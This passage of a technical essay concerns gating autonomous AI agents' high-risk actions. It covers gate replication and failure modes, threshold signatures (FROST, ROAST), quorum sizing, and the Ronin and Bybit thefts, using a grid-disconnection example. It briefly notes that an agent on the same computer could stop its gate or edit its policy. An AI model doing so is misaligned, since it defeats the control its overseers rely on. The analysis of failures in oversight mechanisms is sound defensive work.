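A separate gate is one more component that can break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a central gateway as simpler to operate and audit but warns that it is a single point of failure. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) lists the same problem among the drawbacks of its own design. If the gate fails closed, an outage in the gate also stops every agent behind it.

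*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares failing closed with failing open. When attackers forged records, failing closed let 1.3% of attacks through and reduced availability by 8.2%. Failing open did not reduce availability but let 18.4% through. When attackers left records out instead, 7.7% of attacks got through in either mode, presumably because the gate could not block actions it had no record of. Failing closed still reduced availability by 11.5%.

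Running several copies of the gate protects against independent failures, but not against faults the copies share. If each copy works 99% of the time and they fail independently, three copies are all down together only one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If a shared fault also takes down every copy 0.1% of the time, total downtime rises to almost nine hours a year, and a fourth copy would make no noticeable difference.

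Google's Zanzibar, which decides who may open what in services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube, shows how well replication can work. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, reported that it answered 95% of requests within 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which allows for less than 16 minutes of complete outage. These figures are now old, and they concern people opening files rather than AI agents taking actions.

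Zanzibar also had to keep its copies in agreement. If someone removes a colleague's access to a folder and then adds a confidential document, a check on the new document must take the removal into account. A copy that has not yet received the removal has to wait or, if a partition hasn't cut it off, query another copy. Copies of a gate have the same problem with one-time numbers.

Replication can also spread a failure, as it did in the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, when one bad policy entry crashed the checking service in every region. According to Ventrata's copy of the incident report, Google had released the faulty code region by region, but nothing triggered the fault until that entry arrived. Google did not release the policy data gradually. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google telling customers that enabling the feature gradually would have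 exposed the problem in testing.

Releasing policy changes slowly would limit this kind of fault, but it would also delay revocations, which need to arrive quickly. A designer could send out new rules in stages but send revocations everywhere at once, in a fixed format simple enough to test thoroughly. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a further safeguard in a company's gateway for AI models. The gateway rejects an invalid configuration before using it and keeps the last good version if an update fails. This keeps the gate running, but any revocation in the failed update does not take effect.

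### Remote service or local copy

The alternative to a remote service is a fast gate beside the agent or the equipment, with its own copy of the policy. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision for a gate on the user's own computer, though in one test the gate refused a file deletion that it should have referred to the user. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds for a gateway on a separate machine, excluding network time. That figure includes two database writes, which at that speed have probably not reached a disk, so a crash could erase the gateway's latest records.

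Remote checks take longer, but the difference rarely matters. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a remote decision, not counting the network trip, and 174 milliseconds for a local one, which was slower only because it started a new program for each check. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which concerns agents that use data shared between companies, reports a median of 19.25 milliseconds for checking an agreement and its revocation before each action. That adds about a second to a fifty-step plan, which would annoy someone waiting for an agent to finish an office task but is negligible compared with the minutes five officials need to read and sign an order.

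Having the client store each decision for five seconds would remove most of the delay. But if the central service fails, the client will keep permitting actions until the five seconds run out. Storing decisions for longer reduces delays but lengthens this period, and the section on stored permissions explains how long to store them.

| Place of the check | Time per check | Age of its information | If the link fails | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
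|---|---|---|---|---|
| One remote service | 53 ms plus the network trip, in Uchibeke's test | Current | No check can finish | Control over every agent that relies on it |
| Replicated service | Under 10 ms for 95% of requests, according to Pang and colleagues | Current, unless the designer lets copies lag | Agents that can reach another copy carry on | Possibly the same control, through any one copy |
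| Gate with a local copy | About 0.2 ms, in the tests of *AgentWall* | As old as the last update | Checks continue on old information | Control over one agent or site |

The last column depends on how each gate is built. If any copy of a replicated service can permit an action alone, adding copies gives an attacker more places to break in. Requiring two of three copies to agree would fix this and still tolerate the loss of one. A local gate limits the damage from a break-in to one site, but an agent that can run commands on the same computer might stop the gate or edit its policy unless the operating system prevents it. The gate therefore belongs on separate hardware, and the breakers should accept commands only from it. Chepuri and Srivastava similarly argue that a robot's controller should never carry out a model's raw output just because the gate has crashed.

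A local gate may also need to contact a central service to prove that its software is still in an approved state. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes that the gate block every action once too much time has passed since the last proof. By the paper's own analysis, an attacker who can keep the link down could then halt every agent in the area, and it recommends several routes to the central service.

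The sensible arrangement for the grid is to keep the offices' public keys and the current policy in a gate at the substation, so the gate can check signatures without a connection. It would use a replicated service only for information that changes quickly, such as revocations and used numbers. If the line goes down at 18:42, the gate can still reject forged and altered orders.

The gate can also crash, so the grid needs some way to operate without it. Chepuri and Srivastava give their robots a short list of emergency actions under a separate policy, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force and asking for help. A substation would probably have a manual switch. But a switch that one engineer can throw alone is another way to get an order approved, and it reduces the authority cut to one for anybody who can get into the building or threaten the engineer. The operator could put the switch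 behind two locks with different keyholders, but one of them might be stuck in the storm.

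## How do threshold signatures keep working when key holders are offline or compromised?

The manual switch at the substation is for evenings when nothing else works. On most bad evenings some of the offices can still be reached, and the operator wants any three of the five to be enough. One way to do this is to give the grid a single private key and each office a share of it, so that no office holds the whole key. Any three offices can sign together, and the gate checks one signature against one public key.

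### Splitting a key into shares

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that a chosen number of holders can recover it and any smaller number learn nothing. When two holders are enough, the method hides the secret in a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer, meaning whoever divides it, picks the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The secret is the value of the line f(x) at x = 0. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16.

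If holder 2 is offline, the other two can still find the line. It rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, so its slope is 3, and the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0, is 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 can't find the secret alone, because a share of 10 fits all 17 possible secrets. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and so on.

The holders can also recover the secret as a weighted sum of their shares, which is the form that signing needs. If holder i takes part, the weight on its share is

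λᵢ = the product of j / (j − i) over every other participant j.

With holders 1 and 3, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1, so the weights become 10 and 8. Then 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228, which leaves a remainder of 7. The weights depend only on who takes part, so if holders 1 and 2 take part instead, the weights are 2 and −1, and 2 × 10 − 13 is again 7.

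To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. In general, a threshold of t needs a polynomial of degree t − 1. Real keys use a modulus of around 2²⁵² instead of 17.

Shamir's method protects a key while nobody is using it. To sign an order, three offices would have to send their shares to one computer, which would rebuild the whole key. Malware on that computer could copy the key and sign any later order without the offices' approval, so the grid would again depend on a single machine.

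### Signing without rebuilding the key

Some signature schemes let each holder use its share without moving it. The easiest to understand is the Schnorr signature, a close relative of the widely used Ed25519. It uses a fixed public point B on an elliptic curve. Multiplying B by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result with today's computers. The private key is a number s and the public key is PK = sB.

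To sign a text m, the signer picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes

R = rB, c = H(R, PK, m), z = r + cs.

The signature is the pair R and z. The gate computes c itself and checks that zB = R + cPK. This holds for a valid signature because zB = (r + cs)B = rB + c(sB) = R + cPK.

The key enters only through one multiplication and one addition, so the holders can each do part of the sum. Holder i has share sᵢ, picks its own nonce rᵢ, and computes

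zᵢ = rᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ.

Adding these up gives the sum of the nonces, r, plus c times the weighted sum of the shares, which is s. The total, r + cs, is an ordinary Schnorr signature.

In the toy example, suppose holders 1 and 3 pick nonces 4 and 11, and c is 5. Holder 1 computes 4 + 5 × 10 × 10 = 504, which is 11 modulo 17. Holder 3 computes 11 + 5 × 8 × 16 = 651, which is 5 modulo 17. These results add up to 16. Someone who held the whole key, 7, would use the sum of the nonces, 15, and compute 15 + 5 × 7 = 50, which is also 16 modulo 17, so the two holders get the same result without either of them seeing the key.

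The nonce hides the share, so a holder must never reuse a nonce. If it answered two different values of c with the same nonce, anyone could subtract one answer from the other to cancel the nonce, then solve for the share.

### Making the shares without a dealer

A dealer who knows the polynomial knows the key, so splitting a key after one person has made it leaves the original weakness at the start. In distributed key generation, every holder acts as a small dealer. Suppose three holders secretly choose these lines:

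- holder 1 chooses 2 + x
- holder 2 chooses 4 + 5x
- holder 3 chooses 1 + 14x

Each holder calculates the value of its line at every other holder's number and sends that holder the result. Holder 1 then has 3, 9 and 15, which add up to 27, or 10 modulo 17. The three lines add up to 7 + 20x, which is 7 + 3x modulo 17, so the holders have the same shares as before. But nobody chose the 7, and nobody can compute it without a second share.

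A dishonest holder could send values that don't lie on one line. To prevent this, each holder publishes its coefficients multiplied by B. If holder 2 publishes 4B and 5B, holder 3 can check that the value it received from holder 2, times B, equals 4B + 3 × 5B. The check reveals nothing useful about the line.

Generating a key requires stricter conditions than signing with it. drand's *Security Model* describes the assumptions behind a working network whose members jointly publish random numbers. While the members generate a key, messages must arrive within a fixed time, clocks must agree to within about a second, and fewer than half of the members may be malicious. An attacker who sends different data to different members could leave half of them with one public key and half with another. Signing doesn't require messages to arrive within a fixed time. The five offices would do best to generate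 their key when there is no attack or outage, and the operator should install the public key at the gate only after every office has confirmed the same one.

### FROST, round by round

FROST is the best-documented protocol for threshold Schnorr signatures. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in enough detail for programmers to build compatible versions. A cryptography research group attached to the internet's standards body backs the document, but it is not an internet standard. The document leaves key generation to the user.

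A coordinator, which can be any computer and holds no secret, picks at least t holders and passes messages between them. In the grid example, suppose it picks the regulator, the control room and the duty judge.

In the first round, each of the three offices makes two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = dᵢB and Eᵢ = eᵢB. This round doesn't involve the order, so the offices could complete it before any emergency, as long as they guard the stored nonces as carefully as their shares.

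In the second round, the coordinator sends all three the signed record's text m and the full list of commitments. Each office checks that its own commitments appear in the list, and computes

ρᵢ = H(PK, m, the list, i)

R = the sum of Dᵢ + ρᵢEᵢ over the three offices

c = H(R, PK, m)

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ.

Each signer sends back its zᵢ and deletes its nonces. The coordinator adds the three zᵢ values to get z and checks the finished signature before sending it to the gate.

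The second nonce and the factor ρᵢ prevent a forgery that worked on earlier designs. An attacker who controlled one office could open many signing sessions at once, wait to see the honest offices' commitments, and then choose his own so that the honest offices' answers combined into a signature on an order they had never seen. In FROST, changing the text or anyone's commitment changes every ρᵢ, so the attacker can no longer plan how answers from separate sessions will combine.

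Ordinary Ed25519 derives its nonce from the key and the message, with no fresh randomness. Programmers used to it could easily do the same with several signers, but Connolly and colleagues warn that this allows an attacker to recover the key. A dishonest participant could ask for the same order to be signed twice and change its own commitment in between. The honest office would then reuse its nonce with a different challenge c.

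A compromised coordinator can't sign anything itself, but it can stop doing its job or send the offices the wrong text to sign. Connolly and colleagues leave checking the text to application developers, so each office's device still has to show the official the real order.

### Why one silent signer stops a session, and how ROAST gets round it

Suppose the judge's phone dies between the two rounds. Her commitments are already part of R, R determines c, and the other two offices have computed their answers using c and the weights for that trio. The sum of their answers is not a valid signature, and the parliamentary officer can't take the judge's place because he doesn't know her nonces. The coordinator has to start again with another trio and fresh nonces.

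The same thing happens if an office sends a wrong answer on purpose. The coordinator can identify which office did it by testing each zᵢ against that office's public value, sᵢB, but an office that sends nothing leaves no such evidence. Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that FROST isn't robust against either kind of disruption, and suggest excluding offenders from later sessions.

The coordinator needs a deadline for excluding offices that don't respond. If the deadline is five minutes, two captured offices that go silent one after the other would use up ten of the fifteen minutes for which the approvals are valid. A shorter deadline would exclude a judge who was still reading carefully.

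In *ROAST*, Ruffing, Jin and Nick describe a wrapper around FROST that needs no deadline. A coordinator keeps a list of holders who are ready. Whenever the list has at least t holders, the coordinator removes t of them and starts a session with that group. A holder who answers correctly goes back on the list, even if the rest of the group hasn't answered.

In the grid, suppose the ministry and the parliamentary officer both claim to support the disconnection but intend to block it.

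1. The coordinator starts a session with the ministry, the regulator and the control room. The ministry stalls. The regulator answers and rejoins the judge and the parliamentary officer on the list.
2. The list has three names again, so the coordinator starts a second session with them. The parliamentary officer stalls. The judge and the regulator answer, and by now so has the control room.
3. The list now holds three honest offices, and the third session produces a signature.

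In ROAST, a disruptive holder never gets back on the list of holders available to sign, so it can block only one session. If t honest holders are willing to sign, at most n − t others can be disruptive, so the coordinator needs at most n − t + 1 sessions to get a signature. Starting a session for every possible group at once would also avoid deadlines, but with 7 of 13 holders required to sign, that would take 1,716 sessions, compared with at most 7 for ROAST.

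Ruffing and his co-designers tested their own protocol, ROAST, with 100 signers, of whom 67 had to sign, and placed the signers and coordinator on different continents. With 33 signers trying to block the process, the others still produced a signature within a few seconds. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) gives the time as 3 seconds. The signers in the test were programs that answered immediately, whereas with real officials almost all the delay would come from reading the order.

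ROAST requires honest offices to sign the same record more than once, so it would be sensible for an official to approve a record once and for the device to sign in every later session for that exact hash. If two sessions finish, the gate receives two valid signatures on a single order, and the record's one-time number stops it from acting on the second. The coordinator can still crash, but because it holds no secret, each office could run one.

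### The two limits

A threshold signature works as long as no more than n − t holders are missing, and it resists forgery as long as an attacker controls fewer than t. The table applies these limits to the grid and to the cases that Ruffing and colleagues discuss. When they wrote, Liquid, a payment network that holds bitcoin for its users, required 11 of its 15 operators to approve a withdrawal.

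| Rule | May be missing | May be captured without forgery | Most sessions ROAST needs | Possible groups of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (the grid) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 7 of 13 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1,716 |
| 11 of 15 (Liquid) | 4 | 10 | 5 | 1,365 |
| 67 of 100 (the ROAST test) | 33 | 66 | 34 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |

The two limits always add up to n − 1, so each extra absence that a rule tolerates makes forgery one capture easier.

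A captured office counts against both the limit on compromised offices and the limit on unavailable ones, because it can also refuse to sign. Under a three-of-five rule, where an order needs signatures from any three of five offices, two captured offices can't forge an order by themselves. But they can block a genuine one if a storm cuts off one of the three honest offices. They could also get a false order accepted if an official at one honest office were deceived into signing it.

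A thief can also collect shares over time. If he copies the regulator's share this year and the judge's next year, he has two of the three shares he needs, even if both offices removed his malware within a day. The offices can prevent this by issuing new shares between the two thefts, and the section on replacing keys explains how to do that without changing the public key. Once he has three shares from the same set, he can compute s, and issuing new shares no longer helps. The operator then has to install a new public key at every gate.

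### What the gate sees, and what it can no longer see

The finished signature is indistinguishable from one made by a single signer with the whole key. Some versions of FROST produce signatures that existing Ed25519 software accepts without modification. The gate stores one public key, and its settings need not change when an office joins or leaves. This avoids having to update equipment in hundreds of substations, some of which a technician would have to visit.

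The small size of a threshold signature matters more when users pay for each byte. Bitcoin's built-in support for Liquid's 11-of-15 rule required each withdrawal to publish all 15 public keys and 11 signatures, and users paid fees on that data. A grid operator would hardly notice the difference between three separate Ed25519 signatures, which take up 192 bytes, and one, which takes up 64.

The drawback is that the gate can't tell which offices signed. It can't check the approver field in the signed record against the signature, or enforce a rule that the judge must be among the three. One office still can't count twice, because a second copy of the same share is useless. After a wrongful blackout, investigators would have a valid signature but couldn't tell from it which three offices had signed. The coordinator can log which offices signed, but whoever controls the coordinator could alter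 the log.

Threshold signatures also hide partial failures, because a signature made when only three offices still work looks the same as one made when all five do. Two offices could lose their shares in March, and nothing at the gate would reveal the problem until a third failed in December. Somebody therefore has to test the offices regularly, one at a time.

The obvious way to restore accountability is for each office to also sign the record with its own ordinary key, and for the gate to check or store those signatures. This gives up the threshold signature's small size and single stored key. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) bases its whole design on both checking and storing the individual signatures. It is a preprint from EternaX Labs, a company that works on safeguarding digital assets, and it is about cryptocurrency withdrawals rather than AI.

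Every approver in this design passes two checks. One is an ordinary signature, which identifies the approver. The other uses a seal, a number that the approvers can compute only together:

seal = k₁x + k₂

Here x is a hash of the exact operation, and k₁ and k₂ are secret numbers that the members generated jointly, without a dealer, and hold in Shamir shares. Each approving member computes the same formula on its own shares, reveals those shares, and signs the result. The gate checks the revealed shares against cryptographic commitments that the members published at setup, then combines t of them into the seal. Each pair of numbers, which Porechna calls a slot, can be used for only one operation.

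Porechna argues that this protects against a thief who steals three offices' signing keys but not their stored shares, whereas a plain count of signatures would not. She notes that the protection fails if all three offices have already approved something in a slot that the gate hasn't yet used up, because their shares in that slot are then public and the thief can attach them to a different order. An operator who discovers a theft should therefore freeze such slots at once.

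The shared secret may add little to a simple count, because the gate checks each revealed share against that share's fingerprint. Giving each office a separate one-time password and storing its fingerprint at the gate would seem to stop the same thief. The shared secret makes more sense for the more complex rules that Porechna mentions, such as a running limit that no single member can read.

The slots can also run out, and then nobody can approve anything until the members generate another batch. Porechna estimates that 20 members preparing 10,000 slots would each send only about 12 megabytes, and a grid that disconnects regions twice a year would never use them up. But every gate that can accept an order must share one record of used slots, and a network partition can cut gates off from it. Porechna tested her demonstration software with two-of-three and three-of-five groups, and she leaves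 open which existing protocol for making the shares would meet the design's requirements.

### Signatures that would survive a quantum computer

A large enough quantum computer could compute s from PK, which would break Schnorr signatures even if the key had been split. Old signatures need not worry the offices, because an approval that expires after fifteen minutes is of little use to an attacker years later. But the offices do need to replace the scheme before such a computer exists, and substation equipment can stay in place for decades. According to Porechna, a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

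NIST has standardized replacements, but they are much harder to split. Schnorr splits easily because shares of the key add up to the key. SLH-DSA, one of the new standards, builds its signatures from chains and trees of hashes, and the hashes of key shares don't add up to the hash of the key. Porechna cites a proof by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that no threshold protocol for such schemes can treat the hash function as a black box. The key holders would have to compute the internal steps of every hash together on secret shares, which would be impractical.

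ML-DSA, another of the new standards, comes closer to allowing threshold signing because its central equation, z = r + cs, has the same form as Schnorr's. But r and s are lists of numbers that must stay small. A signer discards any z that is too large and starts again, because it would leak information about the key. To sign jointly, key holders would have to run this check together without revealing the attempts they discard. Shamir's weights add another difficulty, because multiplying by them turns small numbers into large ones.

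NIST's call for threshold schemes has received three proposals for ML-DSA, named Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. Other proposals cover hash-based signatures and FALCON, which is lattice-based like ML-DSA. The FROST team has also submitted a proposal. The Mithril and TALUS teams have declared patents or pending patents that may apply.

The call is at an early stage. NIST (2026) published it in January and asked for threshold schemes in two classes, one for methods that NIST already specifies and one for methods it does not. NIST wants the outputs to be interchangeable with those of the ordinary scheme, so that a gate built for normal ML-DSA could check a threshold signature without new software. Teams first had to present previews, and NIST received 60 over three rounds, the last ending on 13 October.

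In January, Brandao (2026), in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, told participants to expect full submissions in October, but NIST had not confirmed a deadline by late November. Public analysis and a report that may recommend further steps will follow the submissions, so a standard for threshold ML-DSA is probably years away.

An operator who controls the gate's software has a practical alternative, which is to have the offices sign separately with ML-DSA and the gate count the signatures. Three signatures at ML-DSA's smallest setting total about 7 kilobytes, a negligible load for a substation's line. Threshold signing is worth waiting for where the verifier accepts only one signature and cannot be changed.

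### How one deployed network has performed

The longest public record of threshold signing comes from the drand network. The League of Entropy runs it, a group of organizations whose early members included Cloudflare and the Swiss university EPFL. At fixed intervals, the members jointly sign the next round, and the signature serves as a random number that nobody could have predicted or altered.

The members use BLS signatures, which don't need nonces. Holder i multiplies a point derived from the message by its key share sᵢ, and any t valid answers combine into a full signature. A silent member therefore can't stall a session, and ROAST isn't needed. An attacker who wants to stop the network has to block almost every answer, because any machine that collects t of them can complete the signature. NIST's signature standards don't include BLS, which would be an obstacle for many government gates.

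drand (2021) reported that the network had run without disruption since its launch in July 2020 and had completed a million rounds. In December 2020, drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records, a software bug defeated an attempt to expand from 18 members to 22, but the old group went on producing numbers throughout. The operators' status page showed 100.0% uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026.

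All of these figures come from the operators, but they are plausible because other services depend on the output and a long gap would have been hard to hide. The members are servers that sign a routine message every few seconds or so, and no official has to wake up, read it and decide. The record is therefore good evidence that the machinery is reliable, but little evidence that officials in five offices would respond on a winter evening.

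Faults in delivering the numbers also aren't failures of signing. drand's *Inconsistent `/latest` caching responses* (2024) explains that in December 2024 a relay sometimes served an old number as the latest because its cache was misconfigured. Filecoin, a data-storage network that relies on drand, had a more serious problem in September 2024. According to Pingoru's *Filecoin Outage History*, many of its computers fell out of step for more than two hours with the error "failed to verify beacon". The cause isn't listed there, and the fault may have been in Filecoin's own software.

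*Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) describes a failure on drand's test network, where at least 7 of the group's 12 members had to sign. Two members never completed the key generation in May 2023. A third did not upgrade its software and lost contact with the rest. At a fourth, a new employee overwrote the organization's key by running the wrong command. That left 8 members, one more than the minimum, and the network was still producing random numbers normally.

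Then the members installed an update with a fallback that made some machines send unencrypted messages to others that expected encryption, and vice versa. Too few machines could communicate, and three of the test networks stopped for about 45 minutes. The earlier losses hadn't caused an outage, but they had left almost no members to spare when the update affected several at once. Any calculation that treats members' failures as independent would have missed this risk. The main network was unaffected, and McClurg put its uptime at 100%.

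*drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) reports that a year later, on 18 February 2025, a member found a flaw that had exposed the main network to a much more serious failure. A version released in June 2024 had put the messages that members exchange on the same connection as the commands that an operator gives to its own machine. One rogue member could therefore command the others' machines to accept new groups in their name. By repeating this, it could push the other members out and lower the threshold until its own machines were enough to recover the whole key.

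The team released a fix the next day. The cryptography was sound, and outside experts had audited the changes to it, but the flaw was in ordinary networking code that was part of a 70,000-line review. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on a major network, because pushing out the other members would have been obvious. This is less reassuring for a grid operator, since an attacker who recovered the grid's key would need it for only one order.

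## How many authorities should have to agree, and which ones?

Instead of using a threshold signature, each office can sign the record with its own key, and the gate can check and count the signatures. Nobody can then recover a single key that signs for all five. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, warns against treating the two methods as equivalent. A valid threshold signature shows only that somebody combined enough shares, and those shares might sit on three servers that sign whatever they receive. The draft forbids describing a threshold system as EP-QUORUM authorization unless every share holder also approves the action separately.

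### How a gate checks separate approvals

EP-QUORUM extends Schrock's earlier draft on signed approvals to cases where several people must approve. Both drafts are individual submissions from his company, EMILIA Protocol, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed either.

A policy lists the eligible approvers and their roles, how many must sign, and the time window in which they must all sign, which is fifteen minutes by default. The gate rejects a valid signature from an enrolled official who isn't on the list for that action. It also rejects two approvals from the same person, or from one device key enrolled under two names. If anything is missing or unreadable, the result is "not satisfied".

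One invalid signature invalidates the whole set of approvals, even if enough of the others are valid. Software therefore checks each approval as it arrives and leaves out the invalid ones. The gate then repeats every check, because the screening software might be malicious. An office can also sign a refusal, which it cannot later change to an approval. The draft lets the gate's owner decide how much a refusal counts against the approvals.

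A policy can require approvers to sign in a fixed order, and the September 2026 version fixes a mistake in how that order is enforced. In earlier versions, each approver signed a hash of the text that the previous approver had been asked to sign, so somebody could prepare all the texts in advance, collect the signatures in reverse and present them in the right order. Now each approver signs a hash of the previous approval including its signature, so the judge can't sign before the control room does. The new method still doesn't show that the judge read the request before signing. Schrock claims no formal proof for the method, and the three programs that test it share one repository, so their agreement is weak evidence. A grid operator would want outside reviewers to examine the method before relying on it.

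### The arithmetic of five offices

Suppose each of the five offices is unreachable 5% of the time, and an attacker who wants to push through a false order controls each office with probability 2%. Suppose also that these events are independent. A rule requiring t signatures blocks a genuine order when more than 5 − t offices are unreachable, and the chance that exactly k are unreachable is

(number of ways to choose k offices from 5) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁻ᵏ.

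Under a three-signature rule, three, four or five absences block an order, and the probabilities of these cases add up to about 0.12%. An attacker must capture three offices, and the same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.05 gives a probability of about 0.008%. The last column of the table adds a weakness that all the offices share, which the next part explains.

| Signatures required | Genuine orders blocked | Attacker controls enough offices | The same, with a 1% shared weakness |
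|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.38% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.00008% | 1.0001% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.0000003% | 1.0000003% |

To choose a row, an operator needs H, the harm of a wrongful blackout, and B, the harm of a missed disconnection, from the decision rule for a cut-off gate. If genuine orders and attempted false ones are equally common, three signatures give the lowest average loss whenever H is between about 0.3 and 280 times B. This range is wide enough that two officials who put H at 20 and 200 times B would choose the same rule. If genuine orders are ten times as common as attempted false ones, the range becomes about 3 to 2,800 times B, so three signatures are still best at the ratio of 100 used earlier.

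The figures for blocked orders count only orders blocked because offices are absent. If captured offices also refuse to sign, the three-signature rule blocks 0.30% of genuine orders instead of 0.12%. Storms have a much larger effect. If each office is unreachable 40% of the time during a storm, the same rule blocks 32% of the orders that arrive then, when the grid needs them.

Adding offices can reduce both errors. With seven offices and four required signatures, the rule would block 0.02% of genuine orders, and an attacker would control enough offices 0.0005% of the time. Both rates are lower than with three of five. This works only if the two new offices fail and fall to attackers independently of the rest.

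### When the offices share a weakness

Suppose all five offices read and sign orders with software from one supplier, and an attacker who compromises the supplier controls all five. If that has a probability of 1%, the capture risk under the three-signature rule becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000078 = 0.01008,

or about 1%, roughly 130 times as high as before. Requiring all five signatures would barely reduce it, and would block more than a fifth of genuine orders. Making the supplier ten times as hard to compromise would cut the risk to about 0.11% and block nothing. The shared weakness adds nearly the same amount to every row of the table, so it doesn't change which count is best. It does mean that the count has little influence on the total risk.

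The operator could also use several suppliers. Suppose two offices use one supplier, two use another and the fifth uses a third, and each supplier is as weak as the original. An attacker who compromises one supplier controls at most two offices and needs at least one more. The risk falls from 1% to about 0.15%, even though the grid depends on three weak suppliers instead of one.

In March 2022, hackers took 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 25.5 million of a dollar-linked coin from Ronin, a blockchain run by the games company Sky Mavis. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, which are computers that confirm transactions. If an attacker had had an independent 2% chance of controlling each validator, the chance of controlling at least five would have been about 1 in 2.7 million.

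But Sky Mavis operated four of the nine itself. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the attacker got the fifth signature. In November 2021, a separate organization, Axie DAO, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission, so whoever broke into Sky Mavis could also get Axie DAO's signature. The attacker got in by compromising one employee, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. Although the authority cut was nominally five, compromising one company's systems was enough.

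Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and did not notice the theft for six days, until a user complained about being unable to withdraw money. It had chosen five signatures because some validators kept falling behind, a reasonable concern about availability. After the theft it raised the number to eight. With the 5% figure above, that would increase blocked withdrawals from 0.003% to about 7%, and any company running two of the nine validators could stop every withdrawal.

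Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause, and the company planned to expand to 21 and eventually to more than 100. More validators would help if different people controlled them, but if one company ran most of them, an attacker would again need to compromise only that company. The forgotten permission seems at least as important a cause, and counting signatures would not have revealed it. An operator could have found it by listing every system that can produce each office's signature and updating the list whenever a temporary arrangement ended.

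In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing its keys. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Several Bybit employees had to approve each transfer from the exchange's offline funds, using a web page that another company, Safe, provided. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers had tricked a Safe developer earlier that month, used his access to get into Safe's cloud account, and altered the page so that it would deceive only Bybit.

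The Bybit employees saw what looked like a routine transfer. In its first statement, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), the exchange said that the page displayed the correct address while the attackers had changed the underlying instructions. Andrew Fierman of the analytics company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM, in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, that the employees approved the transfer without checking the full details on their own signing devices.

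Afterwards, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation reported that outside researchers had found no flaw in the program that checks the signatures, and Bybit (2025) reported that investigators had found no break-in on Bybit's own systems. Both organizations had reasons to defend themselves, but their accounts are consistent with each other. The signatures were genuine and there were enough of them, but the attackers had compromised the one page that every signer relied on. More signers would have meant more people looking at the same false page, whereas one signer reading the transaction from an independent source might have stopped it.

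The Wilson Center suggests simulating a transaction before signing so that employees can see where the money would go, checking the raw data instead of the web page, and delaying large withdrawals. A delay would be a poor choice for a grid overload that may spread in minutes, but the other two would suit grid commands well. The judge could have a separate program that shows which breakers the signed command would open, in addition to the order shown on her signing device.

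### Officials who sign without reading

A quorum relies on each signature representing a separate decision, but tired or trusting officials can sign without making one, even when no hacker is involved. South expects people to approve requests reflexively when an agent asks too often, which Huang and Zhou (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. They propose that software block forbidden actions, approve low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person, sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. They assert the effect without measuring it, so the paper doesn't show how many prompts are too many.

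Requiring more signatures can make a false order more likely to get through. Schrock argues in a draft paper that a larger group can diffuse responsibility until no member feels decisive, but gives no data for this. Suppose five officials act independently, and each signs a false order unread 5% of the time. If any three signatures are enough, a false order gets through about 0.12% of the time. Now suppose the operator requires all five signatures, and the officials, each knowing that four others will also check, start signing unread 30% of the time. A false order then gets through about 0.24% of the time, twice as often as before. If the officials had stayed as careful as they were, requiring all five signatures would have reduced the risk to almost zero.

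To detect this, Schrock recommends tracking how often each role refuses and recording when each official received, first viewed and approved a request, so that the gate can discount hurried approvals. A dishonest operator could falsify those times, because they come from the software that runs the approvals. An official can also open the request, wait two minutes and sign without reading it. The operator would probably learn more by occasionally sending the offices a request with an obvious defect, one that the gate would refuse anyway, and counting how many sign.

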